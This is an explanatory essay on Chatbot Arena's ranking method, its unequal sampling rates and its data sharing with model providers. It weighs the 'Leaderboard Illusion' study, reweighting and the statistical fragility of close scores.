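# Unequal sampling rates and data access on Chatbot Arena: do the rankings favour large model providers?

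## How the Arena ranks models and what a developer learns from each battle

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks large language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better answer. LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley and four other universities, opened the site in spring 2023. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site and took the name LMArena. LMSYS said in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the aim of the move was more independence. In January 2026 the team shortened the name to Arena because they felt the platform had outgrown the "LM".

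*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) first set out the method and reported about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 lists 427 models and is based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Images, video, web development and other tasks have their own leaderboards, and the Arena claims more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users across the platform.

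In each comparison, which the Arena calls a battle, the Arena sends the user's prompt to each model, so a developer can collect a real question from a real user. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies had received most of this material, and that training on it improves a model's results on prompts like the Arena's. The study came out in April 2025, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it later that year. Eight of its 13 authors listed Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, as their affiliation, and Cohere's Command and Aya models compete on the leaderboard. Another author was at Ai2, a non-profit institute that also has models there. The authors disclose the Cohere submissions and write that they began the work when their own model, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in battles less often than proprietary models.

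The Arena also has a commercial interest, because it is now a company that sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* indicates the sums involved. So on disputed points, counts that an outsider can repeat are better evidence than either side's description of events.

### One battle, from prompt to vote

A visitor who wants help with a cover letter first accepts the terms of use, which include consent to the public release of her data. She then writes her own prompt, since the Arena offers no presets. She cannot choose which two models the Arena draws, and some models are more likely to be drawn than others. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, whose order is the hardest to settle. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform also changes its sampling weights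 as it adds and retires models.

The two answers appear side by side as Model A and Model B. If she cannot decide, she can go on with the conversation, and both models answer each new message. Then she votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Only now does the Arena show the names. Votes after that moment do not count, and for the next comparison the Arena draws new models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker, since such a vote is no longer blind. (The site has two further modes in which visitors choose the models themselves. The Arena collects those prompts as well, but votes from these modes stay out of the ranking.)

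After voting, the visitor has two free cover letters and knows which models wrote them. The Arena has her prompt, both answers, the identities of both models and her vote. It releases some of this data to researchers and, according to Arena's *How It Works*, shares some user feedback with model developers.

The data a provider (the company, laboratory or university group that developed a model) gets from a battle depends on who runs the model. If the provider runs it on its own servers, the Arena reaches it through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Each request contains the user's prompt, which the provider can store with its model's answer. Singh and colleagues identified 567,319 such requests in Cohere's records. The request does not contain the rival model's answer or the user's vote, which the user casts only after both models have answered. The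 API alone therefore gives a provider a sample of what Arena users ask about, in which languages and at what length. To learn which answers users prefer, the provider needs votes from the Arena, which shares them under rules that give some providers more than others.

A provider that does not host its own model can get less data. When a university group publishes a model and an outside firm hosts it, the host receives the prompts. The group must then rely on public datasets or ask the Arena for a portion of the battles that involved its model.

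Each battle sends one prompt to two models, usually from different providers, so the providers' collections of prompts overlap. If both models belong to the same company, that company receives the prompt twice and no competitor receives it. A provider's "data share", its models' percentage of all appearances in battles, is therefore not quite the same as the percentage of distinct prompts it has seen.

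### From votes to a score

The simplest ranking would average each model's win rate, but that would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena first used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, and since December 2023 it has relied on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. This gives every model a single strength, written ξ, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

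$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

If two models have equal strengths, each has a predicted one-half chance of winning. A computer estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, searching for the values under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. An outcome can be any number between 0 and 1, so ties can be counted. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength does not change the predictions. Chiang and colleagues therefore set the first model's strength to zero so that the votes determine a single set of values.

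The Arena then stretches these strengths onto a chess-like scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With R for the Arena score, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

and one unit of ξ is worth about 174 points. On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood second with 1,520 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fifth with 1,507. Put 13 into the formula and Argon should win 51.9% of their battles, ties aside. From first place to fifteenth the distance was 34 points, or a win rate of 54.9%. The top of the table is thus very crowded, and an advantage worth two percentage points against evenly matched opponents would be enough to carry a model from fifth place to second.

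Each score comes with an interval that narrows as votes come in. In a recent table from the Arena, a Google model with 4,273 votes has a margin of plus or minus 10 points, another with 20,779 votes has 5, and an Anthropic model with 84,375 votes has 3. Quadrupling the votes roughly halves the margin. Under the ranking rule of Chiang and colleagues, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models that cannot yet be separated may share a place. The current table numbers the models in order of score and adds a range of possible ranks. An Anthropic model at 1,507 points, with 15,793 votes, has a range from third to tenth.

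### Licence is a poor guide to size

Singh and colleagues sort models into three classes by the licence listed on the leaderboard. The provider of a proprietary model withholds its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. An open-weight model has published weights under a restrictive licence, which may, for instance, rule out commercial use. An open-source model has published weights under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

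Whether a model is proprietary does not show whether its provider is a large company or a small laboratory. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight models, as is Cohere's Aya. In the Arena's table, Google has entries under proprietary terms, its own Gemma licence and Apache 2.0, and Meta has entries under proprietary, Llama and Apache licences. Alibaba, also a large company, has many entries under Apache 2.0. Inception AI and Upstage, which are much smaller than Google, list proprietary models.

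A gap between licence classes therefore does not by itself show a gap between large and small providers. Grouping models by licence probably also hides some of the inequality among companies, because battles involving Meta's Llama models count towards the open-weight total and make small open laboratories look better supplied than they were. The licence also does not determine who collects the prompts. Anyone with the hardware may host published weights, including the developer, as Cohere did with Aya.

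### More battles, more data, or a choice of variants

A provider can have several kinds of advantage over its rivals on the Arena. These work by different mechanisms, but they are easy to confuse because the same companies tend to have them.

A model's exposure is measured by its sampling rate, the percentage of a day's battles in which it takes part. A high rate brings votes quickly and so narrows the confidence interval around the model's score, which is useful to a provider that wants a firm result in launch week. Narrowing the interval does not in itself raise or lower the score, and the extra votes may show that the model is worse than its first results suggested.

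The number of prompts a provider receives depends on the sampling rate, how many models it has on the Arena, how long each stays there before the Arena removes it, and whose servers run them. Ten models that each appear in 2% of battles bring in about as much traffic as one model that appears in 20%. If a laboratory's popular model runs on someone else's servers, the model can appear in many battles without the laboratory receiving any of the prompts.

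A provider also has to use the data to benefit from it. It might train on the prompts directly, use them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to include in its training mix, or write synthetic examples in the same style. Singh and colleagues think it likely that providers use the data in such ways, because a high rank is valuable. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on providers' motives rather than on observation of their training data.

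Providers can also benefit from choosing among private variants, which are unreleased models they test under code names. Arena's *FAQ* states that companies test different numbers of variants, and that the public leaderboard shows the score of a model that meets both the company's release criteria and Arena's requirements. A provider that tests several variants and publishes the highest-scoring one gains an advantage even if it never looks at the prompts, because each score is an estimate with random error, and the highest of several estimates is, on average, too high.

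Singh and colleagues tested this in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins were around 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, and one pair of submissions is too few to estimate the usual gain. In theory, if those margins were ordinary 95% intervals, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of ten about 17. This effect fades as votes accumulate, because the luck averages out. When the variants really differ, the provider also gains by learning which one Arena voters like best, and that gain does not fade.

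The mechanisms also reinforce each other, because every private variant that enters battles receives its own prompts. A company that tests ten variants to choose one therefore also collects ten models' worth of data. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which advantage, if any, produced a high rank.

### What a high rank can mean

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each model a single strength, whatever the prompt is about. Real models are better at some tasks than others, so their scores depend on the mix of prompts. In one of their simulations, Singh and colleagues used an invented example in which model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If the two kinds are equally common, B wins 55% of all battles and looks stronger. If the first kind drops to 30% of the prompts, B wins only 41%, even though neither model has changed.

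The "arena distribution" is the mix of topics, languages, lengths and tastes that the Arena's users bring. It is broad, but it comes from one website. Singh and colleagues point out that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and that its users skew towards software developers. They also cite a count from a released set of 33,000 conversations, which found dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. A company that sells a model for legal work or customer service has no particular reason to expect the same mix.

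A high rank can reflect general capability, a good fit to the arena distribution, or both. A provider that studies many real questions may well learn to build a model that is more useful to everybody. Its greater access to data is still an unfair advantage, but the ranking of its model is accurate. The ranking is misleading if the model improves on the questions that Arena visitors ask and hardly anywhere else. Both kinds of model would climb the leaderboard in the same way, and the votes alone are not enough to distinguish them, because every vote comes from the same pool of users and prompts.

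## Published rules on sampling and data sharing

The Arena has published rules on which models it puts into battles and what data it shares with their developers, and it has changed them several times since 2024. A few companies could receive most of the traffic without anyone breaking these rules, so the exact wording matters. Because the rules are the Arena's own account of its conduct, they are better evidence of what it allows than of what it did.

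### The 2024 rule and its preference for neglected pairs

Chiang and colleagues wanted to rank models with as few votes as possible. Suppose two models have met n times. The estimate of how often one beats the other has an error of about √(v/n), where v is the variance of the votes, a measure of how much they scatter. One more vote would bring the error down to √(v/(n+1)). The rule gives each pair a chance proportional to that improvement:

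$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

If two pairs have the same variance v, but one has 100 votes and the other has 1,000, the improvement is 0.000496√v for the first and 0.0000158√v for the second. The Arena would therefore draw the first pair about 31 times as often, so pairs with fewer votes catch up quickly.

Variance matters much less. If users split evenly between two models, the variance of a single win-or-lose vote is 0.25, and if they prefer one model nine times in ten it is 0.09. With equal numbers of votes so far, the even pair gets about 1.7 times the weight of the lopsided one. Its extra votes then reduce its weight, and in the long run it would collect only about 23% more votes. (This leaves aside a complication: the variance estimate in the paper also depends on how often the Arena draws the pair.)

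The formula doesn't take into account the models' scores or who made them, so two weak models would meet about as often as two leading ones with the same record. A new model has few votes against any other model, so all its pairs carry heavy weights and it appears often in its first days. This applies to every provider, but a company that launches ten models gets ten of these early periods of frequent sampling.

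Chiang and colleagues measured how many votes the rule saves by fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to 213,576 real votes and simulating new votes from them. Random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate every pair's win rate as precisely as the rule did with 4,400, or 54% more. It needed 17,200 votes to estimate the models' scores as precisely as the rule did with 16,400, only 5% more. The leaderboard ranks models by score, so the statistical case for departing from random sampling was weak even in 2024.

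### Higher scores, more battles

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* dated the platform's first written policy to 1 March 2024. The copy of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* on its old blog, which includes edits from 2025, covers private tests and data sharing but has no rule on how often a model appears, although LMArena wrote in its response that the policy explained sampling in detail. The response also said that the Arena samples the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the user experience.

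Under the policy that LMArena (2025) dated 8 September, a public model's chance of selection rises with its Arena score and with the width of its confidence interval. The policy came several months after the period that Singh and colleagues examined, January 2024 to April 2025. The preference for uncertain models continues the idea behind the 2024 rule, but the preference for high scorers departs from it. Under the 2024 rule, a leading model with tens of thousands of votes and a narrow interval would be sampled less often than newer models, because its pairs would already be well studied. Under the 2025 policy, the Arena keeps sampling such a model because of its high score, so its provider continues to receive prompts even when further votes add little to the precision of that score.

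The Arena's reason for sampling high-scoring models more often is believable. Visitors come for free answers, and someone who gets two bad ones may not come back to vote. The top models also have similar scores, so it takes more votes to separate them. But that justifies extra battles between close rivals, not for every model with a high score. LMArena added in its response that the biggest laboratories have several of the best models. That is probably true, and it means the rule can give a few companies much of the data without naming any of them.

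LMArena gave no formula in the policy for how much more often leading models should appear. A leader that appears 5% more often than an average model would comply, and so would one that appears ten times as often, so battle counts can hardly show whether LMArena followed its rule. LMArena also says in the policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it samples models, but reweighting does not remove developers' access to the prompts they have already received.

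The policy sets one figure, requiring at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. Each remaining battle must include at least one public model. Up to 80% of battles may therefore pair an unreleased model with a public one, so unreleased models could make up as much as 40% of all appearances. Public models include proprietary ones that anyone can pay to use through an API, so the 20% minimum does not reserve any battles for open models.

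Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), drops the general link between a model's score and its chance of selection. A public model's chance is "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models. An undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is probably later, because it covers the agent mode that Arena introduced in 2026. It keeps the adjustments but omits these examples.

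As written, these rules treat models almost equally, though a provider with more models still gets more battles. The rules also let the Arena retire a model, for instance when several providers offer cheaper models with better Arena scores. That condition mostly affects low-scoring models, which receive no more traffic once retired.

### Prompts through the API

A provider that hosts its own model receives every prompt the model answers, including those from the two modes in which visitors choose the models. The sampling rules do not affect those modes, where the number of prompts depends on the model's popularity.

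Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users authorise the company to send their content to the outside firms whose models answer it. They accept that those firms may have no duty to keep it confidential and may use it to improve related products. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives the company broader permission. It may give model developers user content for "evaluating, improving, and developing" their products, and user content is defined to include votes and whether a visitor copied or highlighted an answer.

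A developer's own promises may restrict its use of Arena data more than the Arena does. OpenAI (2023) stated in its terms of March 2023 that it did not use API content to develop or improve its services. If those terms covered the Arena's requests, OpenAI had promised not to train on the prompts it was then receiving from the Arena, though a separate agreement could have allowed it to.

The 2026 terms also forbid visitors from querying the site automatically or scraping data from it, including model names. A small laboratory that scraped battles to make up for missing data would break these terms, as would an outsider who did so to check the sampling rates.

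### Samples for developers

The API does not deliver votes, but the old policy gave developers two ways to get them. After testing an unreleased model, a provider received the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. A provider could also ask for early access to data that included its own model's answers, though LMArena stated no percentage for this. LMArena promised to remove personal information first and kept the option of labelling the opponent "anonymous".

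A developer can see more data than the 20% sample contains. Suppose an unreleased model has taken part in 10,000 battles, each with a vote. A provider that runs the model itself already has all 10,000 prompts, and the sample adds the outcomes of up to 2,000 battles. A university group whose model runs on another firm's servers has only the sample, unless it asks for more and gets it.

In September 2025 LMArena removed the percentage and the option to request data from its policy. The only remaining promise to developers, repeated in the 2026 versions, is that when the Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data to help the provider improve its models. The policy does not specify whether these data include votes, and it no longer states a limit on how much is shared. A test normally runs until the rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, though a provider may withdraw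 its model sooner. Ten completed tests therefore involve at least 10,000 rated battles.

Under the written rules, a developer is now entitled to data beyond the public releases only if it submits unreleased models, and the entitlement grows with each submission. Every provider may submit several variants, as the Arena's capacity allows, but a laboratory that trains many variants can use this right far more than a group that finishes one model a year. A provider's size is not the only factor, however. In its response to the study, LMArena counted nine pre-release models from Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, and said this was two to three times the number from xAI or OpenAI.

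### Public datasets

The public datasets are the most equal way to get Arena data because anyone can use them, but they are small and released late. In April 2025, the Arena released more than 2,000 battles after a dispute over a special version of Meta's Llama 4, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. In July, LMArena (2025) published 140,000 text conversations from between 17 April and 25 July, each with both models' answers and the user's vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 53 models in this dataset and gives its licence as Creative Commons CC-BY-4.0, which permits commercial use with attribution.

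Cohere's records of Arena requests were about four times as large as the public July dataset, but unlike that dataset, they did not include votes. Providers receive requests immediately, whereas the oldest conversations in the July dataset were more than three months old when it was released. For a developer who wants to follow changes in what users ask, this delay may matter as much as the difference in size.

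In its earlier policy, LMArena promised to publish, from 1 July 2025, all the votes behind the public leaderboard along with the models' names, so that others could reproduce the ranking. In its September 2025 policy, it left out this promise and wrote only that it releases a fraction of its data. In its FAQ, it now gives privacy and methodological reasons for withholding full conversation logs, although the July dataset included them.

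In early 2026, Arena released the complete history of its published rankings, covering almost three years. The history is useful for studying how scores changed across Arena's ten leaderboards, but it contains no prompts or answers, so it does not reduce any gap in training data between providers.

### What paying customers receive

According to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams*, the paid service began on 16 September 2025, eight days after the date on the new policy. LMArena offered companies, model laboratories and developers detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback, with agreed delivery times. Customers also get representative samples of the feedback data to check the results. They could also use records of real prompts, answers and preferences for training. LMArena did not publish the size of the samples or a price, and it did not name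 any customers, though it claimed that leading laboratories were turning to it.

In January 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the business had annualised sales of more than $30 million. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, later announced that the figure had passed $100 million within eight months of the launch (Angelopoulos, *$100M in eight months*). Annualised sales are recent sales scaled up to a full year, so $100 million means a little over $8 million a month. Customers pay for what they consume (The Next Web, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026), so sales could fall as fast as they rose.

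Angelopoulos also said that his company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human labelling for the later stages of model training. This suggests that laboratories value Arena feedback for improving models, as well as for the publicity of a high rank. It does not establish that they train on the samples, because a laboratory may pay for an evaluation out of its training budget and use the result only to choose between two finished models.

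LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method and to offer flexible pricing to open-weight developers and non-profit institutions. Using the same method keeps payment from influencing the ranking, but some laboratories may still be unable to afford the feedback samples that their competitors buy. How much flexible pricing helps them depends on prices that LMArena has not published.

### AutoEval and the use of past votes

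AutoEval, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to 30 July 2026, lets Arena score a new model before enough people have voted on it. It uses a reward model, a program that Arena trained on millions of votes to predict which answers users prefer. Arena takes prompts and answers from live evaluation and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers becomes a fractional vote. Under the standard formula, a lead of one unit would count as 73% of a win. These votes enter the usual score calculation alongside human votes for other models, and a ranking takes less than an hour.

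To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored only models that appeared later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the human ranking. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. These are the company's own figures, but testing on later models is sensible. AutoEval would still leave much of the order at the top unsettled, because fifteen models there stood within 34 points of each other.

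AutoEval also sends more prompts to developers, because the new model has to answer real users' questions. A provider that hosts the model receives these questions even though no battle takes place. Arena suggests using the scores to shortlist models from a large pool before a live evaluation. Its description of the method does not make clear whether laboratories can run it on unreleased models. If they can, a laboratory could privately compare dozens of variants in a day and, without seeing any votes, benefit from a reward model trained with votes on all providers' answers.

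### From permission to use

There is much less evidence that developers have trained on Arena data than that they are allowed to. Cohere's records prove that a provider can collect prompts on a large scale, but not that it trained on them. Meta's Llama 4 is more suggestive. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the Arena described the experimental version as a model customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta could have pursued that aim with paid raters and other preference data, so the statement does not show that Meta trained the model on Arena prompts or votes.

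The clearest documented use of Arena data is by the Arena itself. In October 2026 the Arena reported that it had trained image generators on 5 million of its users' votes, and that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The training also rewarded images for meeting written criteria, so the votes may account for only part of the gain, and results for images may not carry over to chat. The 5 million votes are about 35 times the size of the public text dataset of July 2025, so the Arena had far more data than it gives away.

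## Whether more battles raise a score by themselves

When the Arena samples a model more often, the model's provider receives more prompts. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the extra battles make the model's score more precise but do not change its expected value.

### Two equally strong models

Fitting the scores means choosing them so that each model's predicted wins against the opponents it met equal its actual wins. If the Arena gives a model ten times as many battles, both numbers grow about tenfold, so its score stays roughly the same.

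Suppose two models are equally strong and meet only opponents of that same strength, whose scores are already known. One takes part in 1,000 battles and the other in 10,000. Ties aside, the first should win about 500, give or take 16, and the second about 5,000, give or take 50. Both have an expected win rate of 50%, but the typical error is 1.6 percentage points for the first and 0.5 for the second. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the same error in Arena points, where n is the number of votes:

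$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

That comes to 11 points for the first model and 3.5 for the second. The first therefore has an 18% chance of scoring at least 10 points too high, and the same chance of scoring at least 10 points too low. For the second, each chance is about 0.2%. If anything, it is the model with few battles that may get a flattering score by luck, though it is just as likely to get an unfairly low one. (Strictly, maximum-likelihood estimates are slightly off-centre in small samples. For a model that should win 60% of 1,000 battles, the error is less than a tenth of a point.)

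Real entries follow the formula quite closely. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reproduced the Arena's table for 5–11 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 4,892 votes and a margin of ±9 points, compared with the ±9.7 that the formula predicts for a 95% interval. The "high" version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 79,415 votes and a margin of ±3, compared with a predicted ±2.4.

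Argon nevertheless led, with 1,525 points to the Anthropic model's 1,504. The two highest-scoring models had the fewest votes in the top ten, and the model with the most votes, 84,095, ranked seventh. This shows that a model can reach the top without many battles, but it does not measure the effect of extra battles, because newer models tend to be stronger and have had less time to collect votes.

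The 2024 ranking rule doesn't count rivals whose intervals overlap with a model's own, so a narrow margin could even lower a model's rank. In the October table, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,480 points and a margin of 9, so its interval reached 1,489. That overlapped with the interval of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which began at 1,488. With the same score and a margin of 3, Xiaomi's model would have ranked one place lower.

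### Two votes out of 57,477

Removing a few votes can reverse the order of two models, even after thousands of battles, if their scores are close enough. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

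In both deleted votes, a leading model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such a loss affects a model's score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal, because the formula had predicted a near-certain win. But for a model with 5,000 battles, deleting two such losses would raise the score by only about 0.3 points, which is enough to swap only models whose scores were almost equal.

In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that such voters may have mis-clicked or not paid attention. That is possible, but the result does not depend on bad votes, since removing 17 of 109,892 games from basketball records also changed the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much sturdier. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues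 credit the experts and the careful questions. The MT-bench data also covered only six models, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them.

One of the two GPT-4 versions had taken part in more battles than any other model in the dataset, but this did not secure its place. The test is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Readers who took the margins of error into account would already have treated the two versions as tied. However, Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model that was the sole leader under the interval-based rule lost that status after a small number of votes were removed.

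### What reweighting corrects

The choice of opponents affects scores when the Bradley–Terry model does not hold exactly. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If each pair meets equally often, all three models get the same score. If the Arena pairs A with B ten times as often as it pairs either of them with C, A scores about 60 points above B, even though the win rates have not changed.

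Chiang and colleagues described a correction for this. When the computer fits the scores, each vote gets a weight of one divided by the probability with which the Arena drew that pair:

$$\hat{\xi} = \underset{\xi}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\, \ell(H_t, p_t)$$

Here A<sub>t</sub> is the pair in battle t, H<sub>t</sub> is the vote, p<sub>t</sub> is the formula's prediction, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the vote. If the Arena draws one pair in 10% of battles and another in 1%, then 10,000 battles produce about 1,000 votes on the first pair and 100 on the second. Each vote has a weight of 10 for the first pair and 100 for the second, so each pair has a total weight of about 10,000. In the example of A, B and C, this weighting makes the three models' scores equal again.

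This is the basis for LMArena's claim that its scores stay "unbiased", meaning that they estimate the result of an equal mix of all pairs, whatever mix the Arena actually drew. If the weights are right, this prevents a provider from gaining from convenient opponents.

This protection makes the scores less precise, because a single vote on the rare pair counts ten times as much as a vote on the common one, so a stray click there does more damage. The method also needs every pair to have some chance of meeting. A new model cannot meet one that the Arena has already retired, and under the Arena's rules two unreleased models never meet. Weights cannot make up for missing votes, so the Bradley–Terry formula has to estimate how those pairs would compare. The weights also don't remove the advantage of a provider that tests several variants and publishes the luckiest.

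It is unclear how long the Arena has applied this correction to its public scores. Huang and colleagues base their description of the calculation on a notebook the Arena's team published in 2024, and the calculation they describe gives votes different weights only to handle ties.

### Prompts and tastes that change

Reweighting balances the pairs of models but not the prompts they receive. To test the effect of prompts, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 53% of the comparisons on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python, which correspond to leads of about 23 and 585 Arena points. Thirty prompts per topic give only a rough estimate, but chance does not explain a difference of that size.

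No single score can describe performance on both topics. Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" confidence intervals, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, but are then intervals for an average over the prompts that users happened to send. More battles make the estimate of that average more precise. They do not shift it in favour of the frequently sampled model, because users write their prompts without knowing which models will answer. On any given day, a model in 20% of battles and a model in 2% should receive much the same mix of prompts.

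However, a model's score can depend on when its battles took place. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Russian prompts in their data rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that collected most of its votes in 2023 has a score based largely on English prompts, while a later model's score also reflects its answers to Russian prompts.

Users' standards change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, with an uncertainty of about 1.9 points either way over the whole period.

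If "both are bad" counts as a tie, this change would shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. Suppose the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the drop the study found over the 2024 months. The stronger model's lead would then shrink from 82 points to 65, even though users who pick a winner still prefer it just as often.

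The stable order is reassuring evidence, because the prompts for these pairs were changing too. But at one point in 2023 the stronger model's share fell 9.4 points below its starting level, though on few votes, and a flat average could hide pairs that moved in opposite directions. Half the votes came from pairs that users had judged for no more than about two months, so the study is weaker evidence about a model that left the Arena a year ago.

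### Models removed before the change

Unlike a model that the Arena has removed, one that stays in battles gradually collects votes on the new mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated the possible effects of this difference with four models, A, B, C and D, and two kinds of task. D is the weakest of the four on the first kind of task. On the second, its result against B reverses, it beats C 90% of the time, and only A is better overall.

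The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 mostly the second. In one run, all four models took part throughout. In the other, D left after the first 1,000 battles, and every model's rank changed. A and D ranked lower than in the full run, and B and C ranked higher. D kept a score that reflected the tasks it was bad at. B and C no longer faced D on the tasks where it usually beat them, and A missed battles against D that it would have won 80% of the time. Removing one model can therefore distort the scores of the others.

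A constructed example like this proves that the effect is possible, but it doesn't show how common or large the effect is on the Arena, because Singh and colleagues chose win rates that produce a dramatic reversal. The real Arena has hundreds of models, and its users' preferences between unchanged models looked fairly steady in 2024. Even the full run is an imperfect standard, since half its battles come from the old mix. Someone who only has tasks of the second kind would do better to ignore the first 1,000 battles.

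The direction of the error also depends on the model. A model that did well on the old prompts but would have done badly on the new ones keeps an inflated score if it is removed early. The Arena removed open models somewhat more often than proprietary ones, but that alone does not show that the open models' scores are too low. The Arena could measure the effect by putting a few retired models back into battles and comparing their new scores with the old ones.

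Removing models could cause a more basic problem if it split the rest into groups that never battled each other. The scores have a single finite solution only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one battle against the other. In a second simulation, Singh and colleagues gave seven models known strengths and ran 2,000 battles. When every model could meet every other, the fitted ranking matched the true one. When they restricted the pairings so that the models formed separate groups, the fitted ranking misplaced four of the seven. They warn that heavy removal could have this effect on the Arena but do not show that it has. The models stay connected as long as new ones battle some older ones before those are removed, though comparing models through a long chain of battles adds error.

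Being sampled more often does not by itself reliably raise a model's score. Favourable opponents could raise it, but the Arena says it corrects for them, and changes in prompts can help or hurt. Providers benefit more dependably from the prompts they collect. Unequal sampling therefore matters mainly because it gives some providers more data, and its effect on later scores depends on how much they can gain from training on that data.

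## Battle counts by provider and licence

The Arena's leaderboard shows how many votes each model has collected, so outsiders can add them up by provider or licence. Singh and colleagues did this with leaderboard snapshots that the Arena had posted on Hugging Face, which cover 243 models from 42 providers between 9 January 2024 and 23 April 2025. Proprietary models received 61.4% of the votes, 83 open-weight models 29.7%, and 41 open-source models 8.9%.

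Each of the Arena's roughly 3 million votes compared two models, so there were about 6 million model appearances in battles. OpenAI had 20.4% of these appearances, or about 1.2 million, and Google had 19.2%. Proprietary models' share of appearances varied between 54.3% and 70.1% over the period.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of appearances. This is slightly more than the share of all proprietary models, because Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma count as open-weight. It is also 68 times the combined share of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley, which works out to about 0.9%, or some 55,000 appearances. However, this ratio compares four of the biggest developers with four institutions that have entered few models, most of them small.

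### Appearances, prompts and missing battles

Both models in a battle receive the same prompt, so a provider can see a larger share of the prompts than its data share suggests. If no battle had paired two OpenAI models, the company's 20.4% of appearances would have come from 40.8% of battles. If the Arena had drawn the two models independently, about 37% of battles would have included at least one OpenAI model, and about 8% would have paired an OpenAI model with a Google model, giving both companies the same prompt. OpenAI therefore probably received more than a third of the prompts on which users voted.

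The count leaves out the prompts of the many users who never vote. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) reported over 3 million votes but tens of millions of pairings shown to users. Cohere's figures also suggest that requests far outnumber votes. The Arena gave Cohere 43,729 battles involving its models between March 2024 and March 2025. If that was the full 20% to which the policy then entitled Cohere, its models had about 219,000 battles with votes over that period. Cohere's log of 567,319 requests apparently covers only about six months, though some of these are follow-up messages in longer conversations. If users vote equally often whichever models they draw, the missing prompts do not change the providers' shares. Either way, every provider received far more text than the vote counts suggest.

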